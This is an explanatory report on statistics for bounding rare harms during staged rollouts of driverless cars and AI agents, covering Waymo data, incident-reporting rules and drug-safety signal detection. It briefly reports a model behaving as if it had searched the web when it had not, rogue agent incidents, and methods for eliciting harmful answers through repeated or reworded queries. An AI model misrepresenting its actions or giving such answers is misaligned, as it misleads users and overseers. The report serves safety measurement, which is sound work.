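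Outsiders can download the data and repeat the analysis, and Waymo's staff have published the methods in peer-reviewed journals, but the company chose the comparison. It compares its cars with all drivers, including drunk ones, and can't adjust for time of day because the mileage data don't allow it. The comparison also leaves out freeways, so it doesn't apply to the driving that California stopped in November 2026.

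### Statistical power

A stage can end without clear evidence because there was nothing to find or because the stage was too small to reveal what was there. *Statistical power* is the chance that a study of a given size will detect a real difference. In Austin, only a record of zero serious crashes would have been convincing, because human drivers would have had one or none about 13% of the time. Waymo's cars had an 84% chance of achieving that record if they were 95% safer than human drivers, but only a 17% chance if they were 50% safer, which would still be a large improvement. In Atlanta the power was zero, because even a record of no serious crashes would not have been convincing.

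Kalra and Paddock give a formula for the exposure needed. If *h* is the human rate and *c* is the car's true rate, a comparison with 95% confidence and 80% power needs *n* = *c* × (2.49 / (*h* − *c*))² miles. Because the formula squares the difference between the rates, small improvements take many more miles to show than large ones. A 20% reduction in deaths takes 11 billion miles, and a 5% reduction takes 215 billion. Leaving power out of the calculation cuts the 11 billion to 5 billion, but a developer that drove 5 billion miles would have only an even chance of showing the improvement.

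For an AI agent, the more urgent question is usually whether a stage would reveal that the agent is worse than what it replaces. Suppose office clerks misdirect one payment in 10,000 and the agent misdirects two. In a stage of 10,000 payments, the company expects one error from clerks and two from the agent. If it wants at most a 5% risk of a false alarm, it can't raise the alarm until it sees four errors, and the agent has a 14% chance of making that many. With 100,000 payments, the expected counts are 10 and 20, the company raises the alarm at 16 errors, and its chance of detecting the agent's higher error rate rises to 84%. These figures assume one check at the end of the stage, since repeated checks add false alarms.

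### Tasks that are not independent

All these calculations treat each use as an independent trial. That is a fair approximation for serious car crashes, which mostly involve different people on different streets, but a poor one for agents. A customer may give an agent a hundred similar invoices from the same supplier, all in the same badly laid out spreadsheet. If the agent handles the first correctly, it will probably handle the rest correctly too, so the other 99 add little evidence about rare harms.

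Survey statisticians correct for this with the *design effect*, 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of tasks per customer and *r* is the correlation between the outcomes of two tasks from the same customer, from 0 when they are unrelated to 1 when they always match. For a rare harm, *r* is roughly the chance that a task goes wrong given that another task from the same customer has. Dividing the number of tasks by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent tasks.

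Suppose 3,000 customers each give the agent 100 tasks, and *r* is 0.05. The design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05, or 5.95, so the 300,000 tasks count as about 50,000 independent ones. If all of them go well, the upper bound is roughly 1 in 17,000 instead of 1 in 100,000. More tasks from the same customers will not lower the bound that far, because 3,000 customers can never count as more than 3,000/0.05, or 60,000, independent tasks. To get there, the company needs more customers, preferably ones who differ from those it has.

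The Canadian payments stage in the office-agent example is far smaller. If its 40 customers each make 50 payments without an error, the same correlation makes those 2,000 payments equivalent to about 580 independent ones, and the upper bound on the error rate is about 1 in 190. No company would accept an agent that misdirected one payment in 190, but this stage cannot rule one out. For now, customers are protected by the spending limit, because it holds whatever the error rate is.

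Failures can also be correlated across customers. If a bank redesigns its payment page, the agent may fail for everyone who uses that bank, and a design effect based on customers will miss this correlation. Estimating *r* for a rare harm is difficult because it requires several instances of the harm. Until those occur, a developer can only use a value estimated from more common errors.

### What an update does to the count

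The rule of three also assumes that the rate stays constant while the uses accumulate. A developer breaks that assumption by changing the agent's model, instructions or tools. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, defends calculations like RAND's as a best-case test, in which nothing changes and all past driving remains relevant. A claim that fails even this test is certainly too optimistic. The post also argues that developers have some confidence in a car before it drives, and that the realistic question is how much driving adds to that confidence.

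Rates of misbehaviour in language models can change greatly from one version to the next. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured them for several OpenAI models in ordinary ChatGPT use. Extremist content appeared in 0.1 of every 100,000 responses from GPT-5, 2.0 from GPT-5.1, 0.8 from GPT-5.2 and 4.6 from GPT-5.4. Help with violent wrongdoing fell from 35.2 per 100,000 with GPT-5 to 19.7 with GPT-5.1. Even a long record of almost no extremist content from GPT-5 would have been a poor guide to GPT-5.1. Rates also drifted while a single model was in service. In the typical category, they drifted by more than they changed between models, although adjustments to the model's instructions may account for part of the drift.

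A developer could give partial credit to tasks completed before an update. Suppose an agent completes 250,000 clean tasks before an update and 50,000 after it. With full credit for the old tasks, the upper bound is 1 in 100,000. With no credit it is about 1 in 17,000, and with 20% credit about 1 in 33,000. No formula gives the right percentage. The old tasks might deserve nearly full credit if the update only corrects a spelling in a menu, and very little if it replaces the underlying model. Waymo's hub pools the miles from all its software releases because each release has too few on its own. The company relies on its separate review of each release to judge whether the latest one is safe.

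The developer can also rerun old work on the new version. Williams and colleagues took past ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, and had the new model write the next reply. Automated graders then looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of those the team later measured in real use. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser to do sums while behaving as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the true figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. On average the method did no better than assuming the previous model's rates would continue, but it was usually closer for behaviours whose rates changed by half or more.

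Replaying conversations lets a developer examine a new model without exposing anyone to it, but very rare harms can still go unseen. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a sample of one million has about a 90% chance of containing no instance of it. Unfamiliar kinds of failure are even harder to find, because a reviewer may overlook a single case. Williams and colleagues assumed that they would reliably notice a new misbehaviour in their audit only if it occurred at least ten times in the sample. With about 700,000 responses, and allowing for up to ten new types of misbehaviour, they could be confident of detecting rates down to about 1 in 35,000, compared with 1 in 233,000 under the rule of three.

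Agents are also harder to replay than conversations, because their results depend on files, websites and accounts that have since changed. Letting an unreleased agent act on the live versions could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. The OpenAI team instead had another language model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions by the company's own staff. A judge model then tried to pick the real session from each pair of real and simulated sessions. It wrongly chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time at first, and 49.5% of the time, close to chance, once the imitating model had the original session, a copy of the code and other aids. The simulations were then almost indistinguishable from real sessions, at least for coding and to that judge.

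### Near misses and milder harms

A small stage can also provide evidence through events that are more common than the harm itself. Over the 8.6 million miles Waymo's cars drove in Atlanta, human drivers would have had about 56 crashes with an injury of any severity, and Waymo's cars had about seven. That mileage was ample for comparing injury crashes in general, though too low to settle the question of serious injuries.

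Agents also produce near misses. In approval mode, each payment that a person rejects is one. So is each attempt to open a file that the agent has no permission to read. If a stage had forty rejected payments and no misdirected ones, the company could study what the forty had in common.

It is hard to estimate rare harms from common ones. Kusano and colleagues observe that severe crashes often differ in kind from mild ones, so a car may reduce one much more than the other. The figures on Waymo's hub support this. Its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers would have had, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Among human drivers in these cities, about one injury crash in 18 is serious. Applying that ratio to Waymo's roughly 183 injury crashes gives an estimate of ten serious ones, but there were three.

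In that case the proxy overstated the risk, but a proxy for an agent's harms could understate it. Reviewers reject payments that look wrong, such as those with an extra zero, but they may approve a payment to a fraudster who has copied a supplier's invoice, and no near miss would be recorded. If engineers adjust the agent until reviewers reject fewer payments, they may remove the visible errors without reducing the fraud.

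Estimates of how often the mildest events normally happen also differ widely. For San Francisco, Kusano and colleagues found one human benchmark of 10.5 crashes of any kind per million miles, from police records with a correction for unreported crashes, and another of 64.9, from ride-hailing cars fitted with sensors. A company could look much safer than human drivers or no safer, depending on which benchmark it chose. An office that starts to log every rejected payment faces the same problem, since it probably never logged the mistakes its clerks fixed on their own.

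### Forecasting from the worst cases

With language models, a developer can also ask the same question many times. A model that refuses a dangerous request once may comply on the thousandth attempt, because it chooses its words partly at random. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predicted failures that had not yet happened by measuring each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model responds to it with the unwanted behaviour. These probabilities distinguish a one-in-a-million chance of failure from a one-in-a-hundred chance, while a test that records only pass or fail treats them alike.

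The forecast uses extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probability among a set of queries tends to grow in a regular way as the number of queries grows. If *p* is that highest probability, −ln *p* shrinks by about the same proportion with each tenfold increase in queries.

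Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance. The values of −ln *p* are 9.2 and 6.9, a fall of a quarter. If −ln *p* falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in queries, it reaches 5.2 and then 3.9. The worst of 10,000 queries should then have a chance of about 1 in 180, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 50. In practice, the team fitted a line to the ten highest values in the test set and extended it.

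The researchers tested the method on Anthropic's Claude models, mainly with requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, and the prediction was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses were very large. The researchers also predicted the chance that at least one query in as many as 500,000 would succeed, with an average error of a factor of about 20 when they used 1,000 test queries. Errors of that size are tolerable for deciding which danger to investigate, but far too large for certifying that a rate is below a limit.

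The range was at most three orders of magnitude, for instance from 100 queries to 100,000, while popular models receive billions of queries a day. A fit to ten points also depends heavily on which queries are in the test. Most importantly, the method assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same population. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the population changes, as it would when attackers learn from their failures or a company opens in a new country.

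To save computing, Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which misses every other way of giving the same answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate the chance of any harmful answer. They alter a copy of the model so that it misbehaves more often, sample from the copy, and weight each answer by how much more or less likely the original was to give it than the copy. With 500 samples they could estimate rates near 1 in 10,000, using a tenth to a twentieth of the samples that plain repetition needs. They also found that ordinary rewording can greatly change the risk. For one question about spreading prejudice, the chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 was about one in a million, but the worst of 25 rewordings raised it to 19%. The method requires access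 to the model's internal parameters, and the team tested it only on fairly small models and single answers.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, need no such access. They estimate the chance of a rare event in steps, through a series of milder events. If one prompt in ten produces a long answer, and one in ten of those a very long one, the chance of a very long answer is 1 in 100, and two more such steps reach 1 in 10,000. With as few as 200 trials, they estimated how often models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran on at great length. But they generate the prompts artificially, and warn that the results are for comparing models under the same conditions and do not estimate rates in real use. *PosteriorBench* (2026) addresses the related task of finding realistic examples of a behaviour too rare to turn up in ordinary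 sampling, so that developers can see what it might look like before release.

All of these methods score a model's written response to a prompt, but an agent's mistake may depend on a web page it opened forty steps into a task, or on what a supplier wrote back. The office-agent company could use such forecasts to choose which payments to check by hand, but it would still need a record of real payments to bound how many are misdirected.

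## Collecting reports of harm and counting use

Calculating an agent's error rate on real payments requires a count of the payments that went wrong and a count of all the payments it made. Drug regulators have collected reports of harm for sixty years but often don't know how many people took the drug. Waymo knows its mileage precisely, but the federal order that requires it to report crashes doesn't require it to report mileage. For AI agents, usually only the developer has a count of use, and nobody has a good count of the harms.

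### Passive and active surveillance of medicines

Most countries monitor approved drugs mainly through *passive* reporting, in which an authority waits for people to send reports. Britain's Yellow Card scheme, set up in 1964 after the thalidomide disaster, works this way. The US Food and Drug Administration runs a similar system for drugs, FAERS, and jointly runs one for vaccines, VAERS, with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Manufacturers must report to FAERS, but reporting is voluntary for doctors and patients.

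Passive reporting is cheap, covers a whole country and can reveal a harm that nobody thought to look for. But most harms go unreported. Hazell and Shakir's *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared official reports with the reactions researchers found by other means. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported.

That share varies so much between harms that analysts can't get a fair estimate by multiplying all the reports by about 17. Rosenthal and Chen estimated in 1995 that VAERS received reports of about 72% of the polio cases caused by the oral polio vaccine, but fewer than 1% of rashes after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Paralysis is severe and doctors knew the vaccine could cause it, whereas a rash is mild and has many possible causes. Reporting of an agent's errors probably varies in the same way. A customer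 will report a missing $900, but may never connect a wrong figure in an old spreadsheet with the agent.

Publicity can also change the share of harms that people report. In 2007 the maker of a thyroid tablet used in New Zealand changed its inactive ingredients. The country's monitoring centre had received 14 reports about the drug in 30 years. It received more than 1,400 in the next 18 months, about 2,000 times the earlier yearly rate. *Thyroxine: anatomy of a health scare* (Faasse, Cundy and Petrie, 2009) reports that the active ingredient was the same and that reports were most frequent where media coverage was most intense. Bad reactions to the switch may well explain some of the reports, but not an increase of that size. An agent launched in a new country amid heavy press coverage could produce a similar surge in reports without being any more dangerous there.

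*Active* surveillance starts from a known group of people and looks for harm among them. The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a partnership between the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and several large healthcare organisations, uses the records of more than ten million patients. These show who received which vaccine and who later went to hospital, so the counts of vaccinations and hospital visits come from the same population. The system counts a child's seizure even if no one suspects the vaccine. The Food and Drug Administration's Sentinel system does much the same for drugs, largely with insurance claims.

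Active surveillance also misses some harms, including those to people who never see a doctor, those from doses that never reach the patient's record, and those without a diagnostic code. Analysts have to decide what to look for, so regulators need passive reports to learn of unexpected harms and active surveillance to measure rates of harm. For the office agent, customer complaints would be the passive system. The company could build an active one by checking each payment against the invoice and the bank's confirmation, whether or not anyone complained.

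### The federal crash order

Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the current rules, which took effect in June 2025 and run until April 2028. The rules apply to companies the agency has named and cover crashes in which the automated system was on at any point from 30 seconds before the impact.

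A company must report a driverless-car crash within five days if anyone is killed or taken to hospital, an airbag deploys, a vehicle is towed, or a pedestrian, cyclist or anyone else outside a car is struck. It must report less serious crashes monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or its own car did the striking. The time limit starts when the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it has not verified the facts. Fines can reach $27,874 per violation per day.

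This should capture a far larger share of harms than passive drug reporting does, since a few companies own most of the driverless cars and the cars record their own collisions. But the order doesn't require companies to report mileage. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) describes the order as an early warning of defects, not a programme for comparing rates. An investigator deciding whether to examine a braking fault needs the details of one crash, not the total miles driven. The agency also declined to require reports of near misses, because they would add to the companies' burden. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety was among the organisations that had raised problems with the requirements.

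Companies may also ask the agency to keep three items confidential: the version of the driving system, whether the car was within its operating conditions, and the written account of the crash. Outsiders would most want these items when judging a staged rollout. Companies no longer have to file a monthly report for months without crashes, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company had no crashes or failed to report them.

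### Supplying the missing miles

In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) estimated that crashes fell from about 9.4 per million miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025, although the number of relevant crashes in federal data rose from 537 to 1,021. They estimated the mileage from public sources, combining a trade association's estimates, Waymo's announcements of its total miles and a guess at Waymo's share of the industry. This gave about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025.

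The 2025 rate depends heavily on the guess at Waymo's share, for which the team averaged two figures, 49% and 68%. The rate would be about 4.4 per million miles with 49% alone and about 7.5 with 68%, so it fell either way. A change in the reporting rules is harder to allow for. In June 2025 NHTSA stopped requiring reports of some minor crashes and most duplicate reports, which may account for part of the fall.

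The example illustrates the framework's main idea, that a raw count of incidents depends on how much people use a system, how often each use causes harm, and how often anyone reports the harm. Mengesha and colleagues estimate use and harm separately for two periods and classify the trend. The risk is "escalating" if use and harm per use both rise, "mitigating" if use rises while harm per use falls, "concentrating" if use falls while harm per use rises, and "receding" if neither rises. When the data are too poor to support any label, analysts should say so, as the team did for AI-assisted cyberattacks on large financial firms.

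Comparing two periods cancels out under-reporting only if the share of harms reported stays the same, and the New Zealand scare shows that this share can change greatly. The labels also show only the direction of a change, not its size. If a developer gives an agent to ten times as many customers while halving its error rate, the label is "mitigating" even though five times as many people are harmed.

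### School buses in Austin

Texas drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. Buses in the Austin Independent School District carry cameras that record vehicles passing the extended stop arm. By November 20, 2025, the district had documented 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. In one, according to the district's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

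None of these passes caused a collision, so the crash order did not require Waymo to report them, and they did not affect its injury statistics. The order worked as intended after a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on January 23, 2026. The company told the agency that day and filed the required report five days later, according to NHTSA (2026).

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) links the fault to a feature meant to keep its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, the software could treat a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and move the car on.

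Waymo's own monitoring detected the first known case on September 22, three days before the first police citation linked to the fault, so the company did not depend on the district to discover it. In October, its engineers noticed that such events were increasing and found the cause. Media reports prompted NHTSA to open an investigation on October 17 (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

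Waymo installed a fix between November 5 and 17, and assured the district on November 5 that updates were in place. The district then recorded five more illegal passes. It demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the company could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused and said the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. In December, Waymo formally recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the update.

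The five passes alone don't prove that the fix failed, because some of those cars may still have been running the old software. But the old software cannot explain the later passes. The district reported another on December 1, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*, and two more in January. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) describes another on March 25.

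According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary findings on the January 12 pass, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three other vehicles drove past. The car then sent Waymo's remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth vehicle had passed, a worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove on while the stop arms were still out. The vehicle behind it followed, bringing the number of vehicles that passed the bus to six.

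The headline of *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), in the trade magazine School Bus Fleet, claims too much, because the board had not yet determined a probable cause. Still, the remote agent's answer was wrong, and correcting how the software treated blocked buses, the problem in the recall, could not have prevented that error.

On November 9, 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had been adequate. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that, according to the agency, most of the incidents happened after Waymo declared the fix complete. Schools in Atlanta had also recorded six violations. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre,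 2026). The lack of citations is encouraging but limited evidence, because the period includes the summer holidays and a citation normally requires someone to have seen or filmed the violation.

The district's cameras were useful because Waymo didn't own them and they recorded illegal passes of school buses rather than crashes. They gave the public a count while Waymo was still analysing its own data, and later gave evidence that the problem continued after the fix. But they did not give a rate. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault and the district counted 19 passes. Dividing either figure by miles driven would tell readers little, because the rate that matters is violations per encounter between a Waymo car and a stopped school bus. Waymo could count those encounters from its logs but did not give the number in the recall report. According to School Bus Fleet, the district reported thousands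 of violations that year, the vast majority by human drivers. Humans also do most of the driving in Austin, so outsiders can't use these counts to check Waymo's claim that its cars do better than human drivers.

### Reporting rules for AI

In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues propose a public reporting system for AI, based on a review of 21 studies of reporting systems in medicine, transport and computer security. Whoever designs a reporting system has to decide which events to report, what the reports should include, who reports, how soon, who receives the information, and what penalties or protections apply.

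They propose starting with a short list of severe events that developers must report, such as security breaches and safety-critical failures, and accepting voluntary reports of milder ones from anyone. A long mandatory list would give the authorities too many trivial reports to handle. They would protect companies that report promptly and honestly from punishment, except for wilful misconduct. This has a precedent in aviation, where American pilots who report their own mistakes to a system run by NASA can avoid having their licences suspended. Where an agency already collects reports, AI incidents should go there, so the Food and Drug Administration would still receive reports of faulty medical devices.

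The Austin case shows a weakness in the short list. Nobody was hurt in any of the 19 passes, so a list limited to severe harm would have left them to voluntary reporting, under which most events are never reported. It would help to make a mild event reportable once it had recurred, say, five times in one stage. Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge that the size of a risk is hard to judge from reports without figures for use, and that people can report only the harms they recognise.

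Existing laws are narrower still. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. Starting January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours, and a similar Illinois law takes effect at the start of that year, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Under California's law, a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the Medicare breach probably would not have qualified on that ground.

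The European Union's AI Act has required providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents since August 2025. A separate reporting duty for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, was originally due to begin in August 2026, but the EU has since moved to postpone most of its high-risk rules. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the authorities receiving these reports have no mandate to combine or publish them, and that the California and New York laws do not require publication either.

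Probably none of these laws would cover an office agent that misdirected a thousand payments. But if the agent emailed a customer's personal data to a stranger, Europe's data protection law could require the company responsible to notify the authorities within 72 hours, as it could if an employee had sent the email.

Some developers publish incidents without waiting for a law to require it. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents by October 16, 2026, most of them from May or June. Other developers can check their own agents for the same faults. But OpenAI decides which cases to include, and the total isn't adjusted for how much the agents were used. A higher number next year could therefore mean worse agents, more use or a more thorough search. A report published four months after an incident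 also comes too late to help decide whether to widen a six-week stage.

### A minimum report for an agent

An incident report should be short enough for a busy clerk to complete, and the company's software can fill in most of it. For the office agent, a report might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| What happened | $900 went to the wrong supplier; the bank recovered it |
| Who bore the harm | The customer, and the supplier who was paid late |
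| Action and permission | A payment, under permission to pay bills |
| Human involvement | A clerk approved the payment |
| Version | The model, instructions and tools in use at the time |
| Place in the rollout | Canada, stage 3 |
| Dates | When the error happened, when someone noticed, when they reported it |
| How it came to light | The unpaid supplier complained |
| Log reference | A number that leads investigators to the stored record |

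The form has no field for the cause, because the person reporting seldom knows it. In Austin, the entry on human involvement would have distinguished the remote agent's mistake from the software fault. The software version and the date of the error would have shown which passes happened before the car involved received the fix.

People outside the customer's office also need a way to report harm. A supplier who receives a garbled order may not know that an agent wrote it. If every email and payment from the agent carried a label with the company's name and a reporting address, suppliers and banks could serve the same role as the school district, with records that the developer does not control.

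### A usable count of use

The denominator should count opportunities for the harm in question. Suppose the 40 Canadian customers give the agent 100,000 tasks, of which 2,000 are payments, and the agent misdirects one payment. The error rate is 1 in 100,000 tasks but 1 in 2,000 payments, and only the second figure measures how safely the agent pays bills. Similarly, the company would divide leaks by messages sent, and corrupted records by changes made. The number of users is a poor substitute, because one customer may make three payments a month and another three hundred.

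The company should break down each count by version, country, permission and whether a person approved the action. It should also record how many customers produced the total, since tasks from the same customer tend to succeed or fail together. Before the stage begins, it should settle its definitions, including whether a failed payment that the agent retries counts once or twice. Otherwise a change in counting could look like a change in safety, as may have happened with the crash data in 2025.

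The company can then estimate how many harms go unreported by checking a random sample. In a later stage with 100,000 payments, for example, customers might report five misdirected ones. If staff check 5,000 randomly chosen payments against bank records and find two misdirected, that suggests about 40 in all, of which customers reported one in eight. Because the sample contains only two, the true total could plausibly be from 5 to about 140, and the company would need a larger sample before relying on the estimate. Even so, the sample gives it reason to doubt that customers reported every misdirected payment.

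### Privacy

An agent's logs can contain a customer's contracts, medical letters and passwords, along with the details of people who never agreed to deal with an agent. Counting use requires none of this information. For example, a log entry can record that version 12 made a payment in Canada with a clerk's approval, and omit the payee and the amount.

Sentinel checks for harm without collecting everyone's records in one place. Its analysts send a program to each participating organisation, which runs it on its own data and returns mostly totals. The office-agent company could likewise run its payment checks on the customer's system and receive only the number of mismatches. That number doesn't explain what caused them, so when a check finds a mismatch, the company could ask the customer for permission to examine that task. It could limit access to a few investigators and delete the material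 after a fixed period.

Removing names from a report does not always hide who was involved. If the Irish stage has only three customers and one is a dental practice, a published report of a patient file leaked from a dentist in Ireland identifies the practice. The company could instead publish totals for the whole stage and give the regulator the full report in confidence. It should still publish the agent's version and the permission involved, because they identify no patient and outsiders need them to tell an old fault from a new one.

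## Finding unexpected harms in reports

The office-agent company can check payments against invoices because it knows that an agent might pay the wrong supplier. Drug regulators also have to find harms that nobody thought to check for, often without knowing how many patients took the drug. VigiBase, the World Health Organization's global database, held nearly 40 million usable reports of suspected side effects at the end of 2024, far too many for experts to read. Regulators therefore rely on *disproportionality analysis*, which searches for harms that make up an unusually large share of one product's reports.

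### Comparing shares of reports

Suppose a public database holds 3,200 reports about AI agents. Of these, 200 concern agents with permission to make payments, and 12 of the 200 describe an unauthorised payment. Of the 3,000 reports about agents without that permission, 30 describe an unauthorised payment, perhaps because the agent used a card saved in the browser.

| Reports about | Unauthorised payment | Any other harm | Total |
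|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with payment permission | *a* = 12 | *b* = 188 | 200 |
| Other agents | *c* = 30 | *d* = 2,970 | 3,000 |
| All agents | 42 | 3,158 | 3,200 |

The *proportional reporting ratio* divides one share by the other: [*a*/(*a* + *b*)] / [*c*/(*c* + *d*)]. Here that is 6% divided by 1%, or 6. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, developed the measure using Britain's Yellow Card reports. They counted a drug-harm pair as a signal if it had at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts differ from those expected by chance, and a single comparison reaches 4 by chance about 5% of the time. In the example, chi-squared is about 36.

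The *reporting odds ratio* is *ad*/*bc*, or 6.3 here. Analysts usually require at least three reports and a 95% confidence interval entirely above 1.

The *information component* compares the observed count with an expected one. *A Bayesian neural network method for adverse drug reaction signal generation* (Bate, Lindquist and Edwards, 1998) introduced the measure. If agents with payment permission drew the same mix of complaints as the whole database, they would have 200 × 42/3,200 = 2.625 reports of unauthorised payments. In its present form, the measure adds 0.5 to both the observed 12 and the expected 2.625 as a precaution, then takes the base-2 logarithm of their ratio. The result is log₂(12.5/3.125) = 2, which corresponds to four times as many reports as expected after the adjustment. The usual threshold is that the lower end of the 95% interval must exceed 0, and in this example the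 lower end is about 1.

These measures can all be calculated without knowing the number of customers or payments. If twice as many people used agents with payment permission, or if those people became twice as likely to report every kind of harm, the 12 and the 188 would both double and the share would still be 6%. If people became twice as likely to report unauthorised payments, whichever agent made them, the odds ratio would stay at 6.3 and the proportional ratio would fall only to 5.7.

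But the ratio depends on how many other complaints these agents receive, so a ratio of 6 does not mean that they make unauthorised payments six times as often. If their developers fixed other faults and the other complaints fell from 188 to 88, unauthorised payments would make up 12% of the reports and the ratio would double, even though the agents were making as many of them as before. The ratio may also be high because an agent with permission to pay has more opportunities to pay wrongly. An investigator would learn more by comparing one payment agent with other payment agents.

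### Small counts

Regulators screen every product against every harm. *Bayesian data mining in large frequency tables* (1999), by the statistician William DuMouchel, concerns tables with millions of cells, most of which contain one report or none. In such a table, a single report can produce an enormous ratio of observed to expected reports. If analysts expect 0.01 reports of a particular agent deleting a calendar and receive one, the ratio is 100. A list ranked by raw ratios would begin with thousands of such coincidences.

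The remedy is *shrinkage*, which pulls each ratio toward 1, most strongly where there are few reports. A simple method is to add 0.5 to both counts. This lowers the calendar ratio from 100 to 2.9, but lowers the ratio for unauthorised payments only from 4.6 to 4.

DuMouchel's method uses the whole table to decide how much to shrink. It treats each count *n* as a Poisson variable with mean *λE*, where *E* is the expected count and *λ* is the true ratio for that combination. It then assumes that the true ratios across the table follow a mixture of two gamma distributions, a flexible family of curves for positive quantities:

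*λ* ~ *P* × Gamma(*α*₁, *β*₁) + (1 − *P*) × Gamma(*α*₂, *β*₂)

One curve can describe most combinations, which are ordinary, and the other the few with high ratios. A computer finds the five numbers that best fit all the cells together. The method is called *empirical* Bayes because this starting assumption comes from the data. For each combination, Bayes' theorem turns each Gamma(*α*, *β*) into Gamma(*α* + *n*, *β* + *E*) and shifts weight toward the curve under which the observed count was more likely. The combination's score is exp(E[ln *λ* | *n*]), the geometric mean of the updated distribution.

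Suppose the fit puts 95% of combinations in a group whose ratios average 1 (*α* = *β* = 2) and 5% in a group whose ratios average 5 (*α* = 1, *β* = 0.2). The calendar report then scores 1.8 and the unauthorised payments score 3.4. Analysts often also require the lower 5% limit of the distribution to exceed 2. For the unauthorised payments it is about 1.95, so the 12 reports narrowly fail this test, although they easily pass Evans and colleagues' test.

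The choice of threshold generally matters more than the choice of formula. *Advancing regulatory science, advancing regulatory practice*, a summary of the European research project PROTECT, recommends choosing the formula mainly for convenience. The threshold should depend on how early the regulator wants to learn of a possible harm and how many alarms its staff can investigate.

### How often the alarms are right

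When Evans and colleagues applied their thresholds to 15 new drugs with many reports, they got 481 signals. Of these, 70% were known side effects, 13% probably came from the patients' illnesses, and 17%, or about 80, needed investigation. Bate and colleagues found 1,004 combinations above their threshold in one quarterly update of the World Health Organization's database. Of these, 53 were potentially serious reactions to new drugs, and 12 of the 53 were missing from the standard reference works. Routine screening of the same database later gave early warning of glaucoma from topiramate, an epilepsy drug, according to *Bayesian confidence propagation neural network* (2007).

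Successes like that don't show how many harms the screening misses. *Leveraging the Variability of Pharmacovigilance Disproportionality Analyses to Improve Signal Detection Performances* (Khouri, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) tested this with a reference list of 165 real and 234 false pairings of a drug with a harm such as liver injury or a heart attack. In VigiBase, the standard odds-ratio analysis missed 36% of the real pairs and flagged 7% of the false ones.

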